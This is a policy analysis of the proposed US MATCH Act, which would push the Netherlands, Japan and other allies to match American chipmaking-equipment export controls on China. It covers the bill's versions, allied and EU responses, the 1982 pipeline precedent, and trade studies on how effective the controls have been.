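The Dutch government also wants to preserve the influence that ASML gives Europe. Pascoe reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in November 2026 that ASML's technology was one of the few for which both China and the United States depended on Europe. If Washington decided where ASML could sell, the Dutch government would have less to offer or threaten in a dispute with either country. Neither compensation for lost sales nor more consistent American rules on Nvidia's chips would remove that concern.

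### The case against waiting

American toolmakers have lost sales to Chinese companies on US lists, while ASML and Tokyo Electron sold those companies more in 2024 than in 2022. In Congress's view, allied caution means American firms lose revenue for a security benefit that everyone shares. This complaint is fairer about Tokyo Electron than about ASML, because ASML has no American rival in lithography.

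Delay also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stored enough for three years of expansion. If so, a ban on new sales would do little to slow either company before about 2029.

Threatening a ban can also lead companies to order early. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 with a 150-day period for allies to adjust, which gave Chinese companies a reason to place orders long before any vote. Only a sudden ban agreed in private would have avoided this, and the allies had little interest in one.

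Stockpiled machines still need parts and maintenance. IO+ reports that output at Chinese factories would begin to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help, though Chinese engineers and copied parts might delay this. Each year of further sales makes restricting service a more important control, but also a riskier one for the Netherlands, because ASML would have to abandon more customers under contract. Under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company can face heavy penalties for breaking a contract to comply with another country's sanctions.

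## Can the United States compel its allies to match its controls?

The United States can probably stop many sales by allied companies, because those companies need American parts, software and customers. It has less power over allied governments, which write their own control lists, decide licence applications and choose how far to help American investigators. The MATCH Act would try to change what those governments do by putting pressure on the companies. Congressional leaders added it to the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, but neither chamber had voted on that text as of 9 December.

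### The exemption American officials could withdraw

Since December 2024, a Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) for chipmaking equipment has covered foreign machines that contain even one chip made with American technology. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still ship most of their machines without a US licence, because the rule exempts exports from 33 countries. These are every EU member except Cyprus and Malta, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The rule doesn't exempt exports from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, where companies also make chipmaking equipment.

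The exemption generally depends on where a shipment starts. A Dutch company that ships a covered machine from the Netherlands doesn't need a US licence under this rule, but it may need one to ship the same machine from a warehouse in Singapore.

The Commerce Department could take Japan or the Netherlands off the list at any time. American law lets it change export rules without consulting the public, and largely shields those changes from review by US courts. The MATCH Act would therefore add little to officials' legal powers, and would mainly set a date after which they have to use those powers.

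### One Japanese machine under the rule and the bill

Suppose a Japanese company builds an etching machine in Japan and wants to sell it to a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced memory chips. American parts make up 10 per cent of the machine's value, and its controller contains a chip from TSMC. At present the sale works like this:

1. American officials presume that the TSMC chip came from American technology, so the machine passes the FDPR's first test.
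2. The type of machine and the buyer match a combination that the rule covers.
3. The machine leaves from Japan, an exempt country, so the company needs no US licence.
4. If the machine is on Japan's control list, the company applies to METI. If it isn't, the company can usually ship it.

A South Korean company selling an identical machine from South Korea would need a US licence at the third step.

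The MATCH Act would give Japan 150 days to match the American controls, so if the president signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, the deadline would be 19 May 2027. The table shows the possible results for the Japanese machine. The refusals it lists are based on the presumption of denial in the versions the House considered between late April and June.

| Situation | Sale of the machine | Later repairs |
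|---|---|---|
| Today | METI decides case by case, if the machine is on its list | No licence unless they involve controlled parts or know-how, or a weapons link |
| Japan matches the controls in time | METI normally refuses | Japanese licence |
| Japan misses the deadline | American officials normally refuse | US licence |
| A South Korean company already owns and runs the factory | As today | As today |

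The Chinese factory loses the machine whether or not Japan cooperates. If Japan cooperates, its government would still make the licensing decision but would have little freedom to approve anything.

### The versions of April and June

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April. It gave allies 150 days to adopt two sets of controls, both with a policy of denying licences:

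- **Countrywide controls** on equipment and components that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This category automatically included every DUV immersion machine, however imprecise, and machines that etch at very low temperatures.
- **Factory controls** on nearly any item, and on servicing, for advanced Chinese chip factories and for all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. They also covered any plant that Huawei and certain other Chinese companies had ever owned.

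The second set would cover ordinary valves and pumps that aren't on any control list. This would close the gap that lets German and Japanese companies sell Chinese toolmakers components that American companies can't.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April, with Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim among its sponsors. It kept the 150 days but described an agreement reached with "positive incentives" as the best way to align controls. Officials would have to assess such incentives, but the bill provided no money for the incentives themselves.

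The Senate bill also made it harder for officials to act against an ally. For each country, they would have to certify either that it had matched the controls or that diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially undermine US security. If talks with Japan were going well but slowly, officials couldn't truthfully certify either, but they could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. The House bill, by contrast, required officials to act against any allied supplier that hadn't matched the controls.

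Another difference was the test for whether China made comparable equipment. Under the Senate bill, Chinese supply had to meet at least 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. The machines also had to be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would have no preference between them and the market leader's. If Chinese etching machines passed both tests, there would be less reason to restrict foreign ones, though Congress had put some types on the list regardless.

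Later in April, Baumgartner proposed replacing the whole House text with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The substitute gave allies 240 days and cut the possible extension from 90 days to 60, so the longest possible wait rose from 240 days to 300. It also replaced the policy of denial with a presumption of denial, and no longer covered plants just because Huawei had once owned them.

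The substitute is ambiguous about servicing. It requires a licence but in most places sets no presumption of denial. Yet officials would have to certify to Congress that they or their allied counterparts review servicing applications "under the same standard" as exports. A company seeking to repair machines in China could expect refusals in most cases, but it would have more room to argue than under the first bill.

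The substitute also named ways to reach a foreign machine:

- Officials could remove the exemptions that allied countries now enjoy.
- They could restrict the use of American components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California, for example, and officials could forbid their use in machines bound for China.
- They could "clarify" an existing rule against servicing or dealing in goods that a person knows someone has exported illegally. A Dutch engineer who knowingly repaired a smuggled machine might then face American penalties.

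In June, Baumgartner proposed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add a revised version to the House defence bill. The revision kept the 240-day deadline but made several concessions to allies. American officials would consult them when choosing which equipment to control, and could keep some certifications and reports to Congress confidential. An allied government could thus tighten its licensing without an American document revealing it to China. The commerce secretary would also no longer need the agreement of three other departments to extend the deadline.

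### How the bill reached the defence package

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that by mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the MATCH Act with support from both parties, and that Senate leaders planned to include the Act in their defence bill. Senate Democrats then blocked that bill over the war in Iran. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Members divided mainly over the war, so the vote does not show how many of them support the MATCH Act.

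In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the chip bills in the final defence legislation, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed the bills. The outcome was still uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay until the following year. Congressional leaders released two drafts that day, including that evening's official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

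*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the House and Senate drafts contain identical language on export controls. Allies would again have 150 days to match U.S. controls, three months less than under the June amendment.

| Version | Time for allies to match | Servicing | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 2 April | 150 days | Licence, with a policy of denial | After five years |
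| Senate bill, 13 April | 150 days | Licence, with a policy of denial | None |
| House substitute, late April | 240 days | Licence | After five years |
| House amendment, June | 240 days | Licence | After five years |
| Defence bill, 8 December | 150 days | Licence | After five years |

All five versions exempt existing factories in China that belong to companies based outside China. In the House versions, a factory keeps the exemption only while a foreign company owns and runs it, so the restrictions would apply if Samsung sold its Xi'an factory to a Chinese company.

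Congress could vote on the defence bill in the week of 8 December. The president could veto it, but he can't reject the MATCH Act without rejecting the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

### What would count as matching?

The Netherlands already controls most of the immersion machines at issue, so it could complete its control list fairly easily. Changing its licensing policy would be harder, because to match the House substitute, Dutch officials would have to start from a presumption of denial instead of judging each application separately.

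When the Dutch government took over licensing of ASML's NXT:1980i in 2024, American officials didn't require it to refuse applications. Under the House substitute, they would monitor how the Dutch applied their controls. If an ally "materially weakened" its controls, including through how it handled licences, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. A few Dutch approvals for Chinese factories could be enough to trigger this requirement.

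The 150-day deadline looks feasible for changes to a control list. In 2025, Japan put a large set of additions into force 117 days after proposing them. Restrictions on repairs that involve no controlled goods would probably take longer, because Dutch and Japanese officials would have to reinterpret their laws or ask legislators to change them. A blanket refusal could also be challenged in Dutch courts, because licensing officials must consider the circumstances of an export under EU law.

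### How allies, ASML and China have responded

Dutch ministers have led the opposition to the Match Act. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). His government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Jetten described the bill as "extremely ill-advised and, furthermore, unnecessary" (ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026).

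Jetten and Sjoerdsma object, first, that Dutch controls already do enough, a view the European Commission shares, and second, that Europe should decide its own economic future. More evidence of Chinese chipmaking might persuade the Dutch government to drop the first objection, but not the second.

ABC News reports that other European governments back Jetten because of how the bill would affect export policy generally. Germany also has a direct interest. The House substitute requires American officials to consider optics, lasers and several electrical components as possible chokepoints, and a country that makes such components would count as an allied supplier. Germany could therefore face the deadline because of Zeiss and Trumpf, even though no German company makes complete lithography machines that compete with ASML's. France has less equipment at stake, but it had already resisted American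 influence over European chip policy when the EU was considering joining Pax Silica.

The Japanese government appears to have been more reserved in public. Equal restrictions would at least keep Tokyo Electron from losing ground to its American rivals, though not to Chinese ones. Japan also relies on American military protection during its dispute with China over Taiwan, so an open quarrel with Washington is riskier for Japan than for the Netherlands.

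ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Stan. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that €5–7 billion of ASML's Chinese sales were at risk, but expected the company to redirect most of the machines to other customers. IO+ put the possible loss at up to $9 billion, or roughly €8.3 billion at the exchange rate ABC News used. That is nearly all the Chinese revenue ASML expects in 2026, so IO+ seems to assume that ASML would lose almost all its business in China and sell none of the machines elsewhere.

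China could use its April 2026 regulations to penalise companies that obey the American law. If that law barred ASML from servicing a Chinese chipmaker's machine, Chinese officials might penalise ASML for stopping work that Dutch law still allowed.

### What could the EU do in return?

The EU's Blocking Statute bars European companies from complying with the foreign laws it lists, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue to recover losses those laws cause. The European Commission could add the MATCH Act to the list unless the European Parliament or the Council objected within two months.

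If the EU blocked the American law, ASML could face penalties in the Netherlands for obeying it, or lose access to American components for disobeying it. The EU's blocking statute lets the Commission excuse a company that would otherwise suffer serious damage, and ASML would have a strong case. But blocking the law would have little effect if the Commission excused the main company concerned.

Experience with Iran suggests that the EU's blocking statute, which bars European companies from complying with listed foreign sanctions, offers weak protection. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the statute's list. Total, Siemens and other large European companies still gave up business in Iran because they had much more to lose in the United States.

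The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, would put pressure on the United States instead of on ASML. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The EU's possible responses include tariffs, limits on public contracts, and restrictions on services and investment.

The MATCH Act seems to fit the definition of coercion, since its stated aim is to get allied governments to adopt particular controls. American officials would answer that they are protecting national security and have the right to set conditions on the use of American technology. The EU Council would have to decide by a qualified majority of member states whether the bill amounted to coercion, so no single government could veto the decision. A group of countries that feared American tariffs or depended on American military protection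 could still block it.

The EU's instrument may also be too slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to investigate, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide. Together, these steps could take roughly six months, before any negotiation or countermeasure, while the MATCH Act's deadline would pass after five. The EU could start earlier, because the instrument also covers threats.

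The EU could also suspend its promise to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, but European data-centre operators want those chips. The EU's greatest leverage is ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, which Intel, Micron and TSMC need for their American factories. Withholding the machines would hurt the United States quickly, but it would also cost ASML far more than the MATCH Act would and encourage American officials to support a competitor. A complaint to the World Trade Organization would do less damage but would be slow, and the United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to a body that has been unable to hear appeals since 2019.

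### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

American officials have tried to control European exports through American technology before. In the early 1980s, Western European companies had contracts to supply turbines, compressors and pipes for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences.

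The European companies included John Brown in Britain, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, which built turbines using General Electric designs. Their governments objected that Reagan was changing the terms of contracts the companies had already signed. The year before, he had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union, so European governments saw him as protecting American farmers while their own manufacturers paid for his policy. Dutch ministers can make a similar complaint about Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

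Three governments or courts openly overrode the American order:

- In early August the British government forbade several companies to comply with it.
- Later that month the French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. American officials cut the subsidiary off from American goods and technology as soon as the shipment left.
- In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned company, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union. The court found that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale.

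American officials imposed similar penalties on other European companies, but the deliveries continued. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions, less than five months after extending them. He presented this as part of an agreement with the allies to review their trade with the Soviet Union, although the French government denied joining any such agreement. Soviet gas began flowing through the pipeline in 1984.

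The pipeline dispute suggests that allied governments acting together can make extraterritorial controls too damaging for the United States to keep. But several differences make the dispute an imperfect guide to the MATCH Act.

European companies could complete many of their 1982 orders with parts they already had, and the turbines did not need ongoing supplies of American software. ASML, by contrast, makes important components in California and Connecticut and needs a steady supply of parts, so American officials could disrupt its production fairly quickly. It also sells to American chipmakers and would probably not defy Washington even if the Dutch government asked it to.

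Western European governments wanted Soviet gas as well as the contracts. ASML's sales to China bring revenue but nothing comparable to an energy supply. The Netherlands has also accepted since 2019 that China shouldn't receive EUV machines. It disagrees with Washington about how much further to go, whereas in 1982 Western European governments and Washington disagreed about whether to restrict the pipeline at all.

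Reagan had imposed the pipeline sanctions himself, so he could withdraw them once they damaged the alliance. The MATCH Act would be a statute, and the House versions would let officials lift the controls on a country only after it had adopted matching controls. A president who wanted to settle the dispute another way might need Congress to change the law.

China is also in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. It buys far more from the affected companies and supplies materials they need, so a European government that gives in to Washington may suffer more afterwards.

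### Would the threat work?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that American technology throughout the chip supply chain gives Washington enormous leverage, but also notes that no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market. A common deadline could solve that problem. If American officials will block the export of a Japanese machine anyway, Japan gains no sales by waiting for other countries to act.

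In the earlier example of two countries selling etching machines, a joint ban helped both because each valued it at more than the $250 million of sales it lost. If country B values the ban at only $100 million, joining leaves it $150 million worse off. The threat can still force B to take part, but B then has good reason to do as little as possible and to drop the controls when it can. How well allied controls work and how long they last therefore depend largely on whether allies share the American aim or are only giving in to pressure.

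Washington would also have to be willing to carry out its threat. ChinaTalk notes that penalties could in theory include fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. Cutting ASML off completely is hard to imagine, because TSMC needs its machines to make Nvidia's processors, and American chipmakers need them too. Doing so could hurt the American AI industry more than China's.

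Fines are much more credible. If ASML carried out a $5 million repair contract without a required licence, it could be fined $10 million, twice the contract's value. Even if American officials detected and fully punished only half of such contracts, the average fine across all of them would equal the revenue. TSMC's decision to stop supplying Huawei in 2020, which Taiwan's law didn't require, also supports the case for pressuring companies.

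Enforcing an American rule abroad would still take allied cooperation. American investigators can't freely search ASML's offices in the Netherlands or interview Tokyo Electron's engineers in Japan. They need allied officials to share licensing records, trace shipments and bring cases against smugglers. A government that sees the rule as an attack on its authority may help less, including on unrelated cases.

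Opponents also warn that foreign toolmakers would remove American content from their machines. There is a precedent in commercial satellites, which Congress put under the stricter export rules for weapons in its defence bill for 1999. A European manufacturer, now Thales Alenia Space, responded by selling satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by those rules, and China launched several of them on its own rockets. American suppliers lost business, and Congress relaxed the law in its defence bill for 2013.

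Chipmaking equipment would be harder to free from American rules. A toolmaker would gain little by replacing most of its American parts, because it would still need chips made without American equipment, and almost no factories outside China operate without it. For example, ASML could buy more light sources from Gigaphoton in Japan, but those also contain chips.

The risk is greater over the five years the law would last. Companies choose suppliers when they start designing a machine, and American parts would carry a legal risk that Japanese or German ones might not. American component makers could lose orders long before any toolmaker escaped US jurisdiction. Chinese factories and toolmakers would have an even stronger reason to avoid American technology, because the MATCH Act would restrict nearly everything they could buy from the United States or its allies.

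## How much difference have joint controls made?

China has lost access to some goods since 2022, but it is hard to tell how much allied rules contributed. The Japanese and Dutch equipment controls took effect in 2023, between two rounds of American ones. Chinese factories were also stockpiling machines at the time, and the Chinese government was paying for many new plants. Economists have tried to separate these causes using trade data.

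### What happened to trade

Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, used monthly exports of 672 kinds of machinery and electronics from 36 economies, between January 2018 and September 2023. Hayakawa compared exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China with what other trade would predict. In simplified form, the equation is:

log of exports = effect of the control + usual trade in that product between the two countries + trends in the exporter's supply + trends in the buyer's demand + trends in all trade between the two countries

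After October 2022, exports of American chipmaking equipment were 63 per cent lower than expected. This figure is 1 − e^−1.00, because the equation uses logarithms and the coefficient for this equipment is −1.00. The quantity of American processors sold to China fell by 56 per cent.

The effects on Asian chipmakers varied. South Korean memory exports to China fell by 39 per cent after American officials tightened the Foreign Direct Product Rule against Huawei in 2020, and by a further 31 per cent after October 2022. Taiwan's exports in its main chip category did not change significantly. Its exports in the category that includes graphics processors rose by about a quarter after August 2022, probably because Nvidia began selling slowed-down versions of its chips to China.

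*The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, by Kim and Cho, uses more detailed customs data, up to March 2024, and matches products to the categories on the American control list. After October 2022, South Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong fell by 13.7 per cent and its memory exports there fell by 31.9 per cent. The average price of the memory fell by 34.6 per cent while the quantity didn't change significantly, so South Korean companies seem to have sold China cheaper chips instead of fewer.

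It is less certain that the controls caused this fall. About 92 per cent of South Korea's chip exports to China matched a category on the American list, so the matching did little to separate restricted products from the rest. The October 2022 rules also put no general licence requirement on memory chips, and the control on high-bandwidth memory came only in December 2024. Weaker Chinese demand for expensive memory, or competition from Chinese suppliers, could have produced a similar fall.

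In *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026), Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino of the European Commission's research service studied exports of both chips and equipment, with data up to August 2024. They compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of the same products elsewhere and of other chip-related products to China. American chip exports to China fell by 22 to 36 per cent, depending on the method. Equipment exports to China from the other economies studied rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year.

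| Equipment exports to China from | Hayakawa: change after October 2022 | Bonnet and colleagues: change after US controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −63% | No significant change |
| Netherlands | −61%, before a surge from April 2023 | Not estimated separately |
| EU | Not estimated | +139% |
| Japan | No significant change | +65% |
| Singapore | Not estimated | +94% |
| Taiwan | Not estimated | −38% |

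The two studies seem to disagree about American equipment, partly because they make different comparisons. If American sales to China and to other countries stay flat after a control while foreign competitors' sales to China double, American sales to China halve relative to those competitors' sales but don't change relative to American sales elsewhere. Hayakawa's method includes the comparison with other exporters to China, but Bonnet and colleagues' estimate for the United States does not. The fall in direct American exports between 2021 and 2025 fits Hayakawa's result better. However, American toolmakers also supply China from factories in Southeast Asia, so some of Singapore's increase may be sales by American firms.

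The 139 per cent increase for the EU probably overstates the effect of American controls. Chinese subsidies and fear of Dutch controls could also have raised demand for the same machines. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, their overall estimate for equipment fell from 66 to about 37 per cent. That is still a large increase, and it supports the American complaint that other suppliers gained while American firms held back.

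### Did the Japanese and Dutch rules reduce sales?

In *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi tested the effect of Japan's own rules by comparing exports to China with exports to the 42 countries and territories for which Japanese companies can use bulk licences, from January 2021 to December 2023. After July 2023, exports to China rose by about 75 per cent relative to the others, whereas they should have fallen if the controls had sharply reduced sales of equipment.

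The controls are unlikely to have caused the whole increase. Japanese export statistics put all machines for making chips under one code, whether or not they need a licence. A Chinese factory might have bought fewer restricted machines and many more unrestricted ones.

Chinese import statistics, which divide the equipment into ten groups, give some support to this explanation. Imports from Japan of machines that deposit films by physical vapour deposition fell by about 65 per cent after the controls began, but these machines accounted for only $77 million of the $5.9 billion of equipment China imported from Japan in 2022. Imports of one group of Japanese lithography machines rose. Hayakawa and colleagues suggest that Chinese factories bought older types, which the controls did not cover, to make power chips for electric cars.

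The Dutch result is even harder to interpret. After the rules took effect in September 2023, Chinese imports in the main group of Dutch lithography machines were about six times what the model would otherwise predict. But ASML still had licences to ship restricted machines until the end of that year, and the study's data stop then, just as the Dutch controls began to have their full effect.

Export controls can also reduce trade in unrestricted goods. In *The ripple beyond borders*, Hayakawa and Ito followed 17 Japanese companies that supplied Huawei, along with their affiliates. The companies' exports to China fell in 2020, when Huawei lost access to advanced foreign chips and needed fewer other parts. Suppliers that spent heavily on research still had lower exports in 2021, possibly because they had customised their products for Huawei. The companies' total sales held steady or rose, which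 suggests that they found other customers.

None of these studies isolates the long-term effect of the Dutch and Japanese controls. For some goods, however, the laws show how much depended on allied governments. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019. Reuters reported in 2020 that an American audit had found too little US content in the machines to bring them under US rules. Dutch cooperation was therefore essential at that time. American rules already cover HBM and TSMC's AI processors, so allied governments mainly add enforcement. The NXT:1980i falls in between, because American officials restricted it for advanced factories before the Dutch government did.

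### What China can make

The most advanced process SMIC is known to use for volume production, N+3, is still in the 7-nanometre class. SMIC uses it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. A teardown of the processor showed that SMIC had packed circuits more densely than before but remained well behind foreign chipmakers in efficiency (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). TechInsights first identified a 7-nanometre-class chip from SMIC in 2022. TSMC, by comparison, went from 7-nanometre production in 2018 to 5-nanometre production in 2020, and began making 2-nanometre chips in volume in late 2025.

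China also has trouble making enough of these chips. Fifteen Chinese companies want SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity for AI processors, and the shortage of that capacity is a more immediate problem than chip design, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Phone chips also use some of this capacity. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*).

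Estimates of China's total AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026, though neither figure counts finished chips.

Memory may limit output more than processor manufacturing does. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each. Huawei could also draw on imported stacks it had in storage until they ran out. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on a new generation of DRAM technology.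 The chips it unveiled were a low-power type called LPDDR5X, not HBM. The article also reports that Huawei expects its Ascend 960DT processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Market shares make China's progress look faster than it is. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But this share can rise because imports fall. If Chinese firms sell 500,000 processors and foreign firms sell 1.5 million, the domestic share is 25 per cent. If foreign sales then drop to 500,000, the domestic share rises to 50 per cent even though Chinese firms sell no more than before. American controls have reduced imports, and the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying American processors even when Washington allows the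 sales.

SMIC's sales also need careful interpretation. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 per cent from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related products that SMIC credited for the growth included power-management and controller chips, which don't need a 7-nanometre process.

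Chinese toolmakers have advanced quickly in some fields. According to CSIS, they supplied 35 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024 and 10 to 15 per cent before the controls. In etching and thin-film deposition, the share was 40 per cent. Foreign Policy in Focus' *The chip war with China is failing* puts the overall share for 2024 at 13.6 per cent, so the two figures may cover different equipment. CSIS thinks most of the gains probably came from factories that make older chips. The averages therefore don't show how much Chinese equipment is in SMIC's most advanced lines.

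China's progress in lithography has been slower. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a DUV immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. Reuters reported that December that the prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive was still dismissive of Chinese progress, but he has a commercial interest in the question.

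### Comparing EUV with machines that China could buy

The three types of equipment below offer a rough natural experiment, because foreign suppliers withheld one completely and continued to sell the others.

| | EUV lithography | DUV immersion lithography | Etching and deposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply to China | No known sales of complete machines | Largely open until 2023; partly restricted since | Restricted for some machines and buyers; many sales continue |
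| Use in Chinese factories | No confirmed production use | Widespread, including for 7-nanometre-class chips | Widespread |
| Chinese alternative | Prototype | Machine in testing | Commercial products with about 40 per cent of the market |

This comparison suggests that access mattered a great deal for production. SMIC built its 7-nanometre-class lines with the immersion machines it could buy, and without EUV it has needed extra exposures to make chips more advanced than that. If the Netherlands had withheld immersion machines as early as it withheld EUV, China would probably have far less capacity for AI chips today. It would also have less capacity for car and appliance chips, which the Dutch government did not want to restrict.

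Chinese companies have made the most progress in etching and deposition, where foreign competitors were still selling to China, and the least in EUV, which was withheld. This gives little support to the idea that withholding a machine enables China to replace it. The difficulty of EUV technology explains the uneven progress better than export policy does.

The comparison's main weakness is that it covers only three types of equipment, which differ in many ways besides availability. The same factories use all three, so a shortage of one changes demand for the others. SMIC might have fallen behind even with full access to EUV. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that could buy any machine it wanted, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost.

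### Did the controls buy time or speed up replacement?

Supporters of the controls argue that even incomplete alignment has delayed China by years. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and a smaller share in 2027. Park argues that Washington could not substantially slow China without the allies that make memory and equipment. SMIC has spent four years in the 7-nanometre class, which supports this view. McGuire's figure, however, reflects American chip controls and Nvidia's growth as well as allied equipment rules.

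CSIS's article on localisation takes the opposite view of the long term. It accepts that the controls have kept China from going beyond 7 nanometres for now, but argues that they gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic tools and help improve them, which decades of industrial policy had not done. Chipmakers had avoided those tools because foreign ones were better, but the controls made them fear losing foreign supplies. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, add that controls by one country may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them. On this reading, partial alignment gave China the worst incentive from Washington's point of view, because Chinese factories could keep buying foreign machines while they prepared to replace them.

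Another CSIS publication, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes part of this argument, pointing out that China's government had already decided to replace foreign equipment. The first major American chip restrictions came in 2018, but a roadmap from September 2015 aimed to basically replace imports in key industries by 2025. The controls therefore didn't create the policy, but they could still have made companies follow it. Before the controls, chipmakers had often ignored official pressure to buy Chinese tools.

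An earlier American rule offers some evidence that controls can encourage innovation. In 2007 the United States restricted exports of certain dual-use goods to China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares affected Chinese firms with firms that used goods just outside the rule. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent. But more patents do not show that firms could build working equipment such as lithography machines, and firms could still import many other goods they needed for research. Controls can also slow research by cutting off collaborators. Chinese companies that had worked with American inventors produced fewer patents after the United States placed them on its Entity List.

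A more cautious view is that it is too early to tell. Few writers argue for this view, but it fits the trade studies best. Hayakawa and colleagues find that Japan's controls reduced trade only in narrow product groups, and Kim and Cho warn that their study covers a short period. Most of the stockpiled machines are still new, and Chinese factories have not yet had to manage without foreign parts and servicing.

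Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between these views:

- **Domestic tools by machine type and factory.** If controls speed up replacement, the Chinese share should rise faster for restricted machines than for unrestricted ones of similar difficulty. It should also rise in advanced factories, not just in those that make older chips.
- **Working chips per wafer.** If SMIC can make 5-nanometre-class chips in volume with few defects, the lack of EUV has become less of an obstacle. If it needs many more wafers to get the same number of good chips, the controls are still raising its costs.
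- **HBM output.** Chinese production of several million reliable stacks a year would remove much of the advantage that the American memory control now gives.
- **Licence decisions.** Dutch and Japanese records of approved and refused sales, by model and customer, would show which machines allied rules actually stopped.
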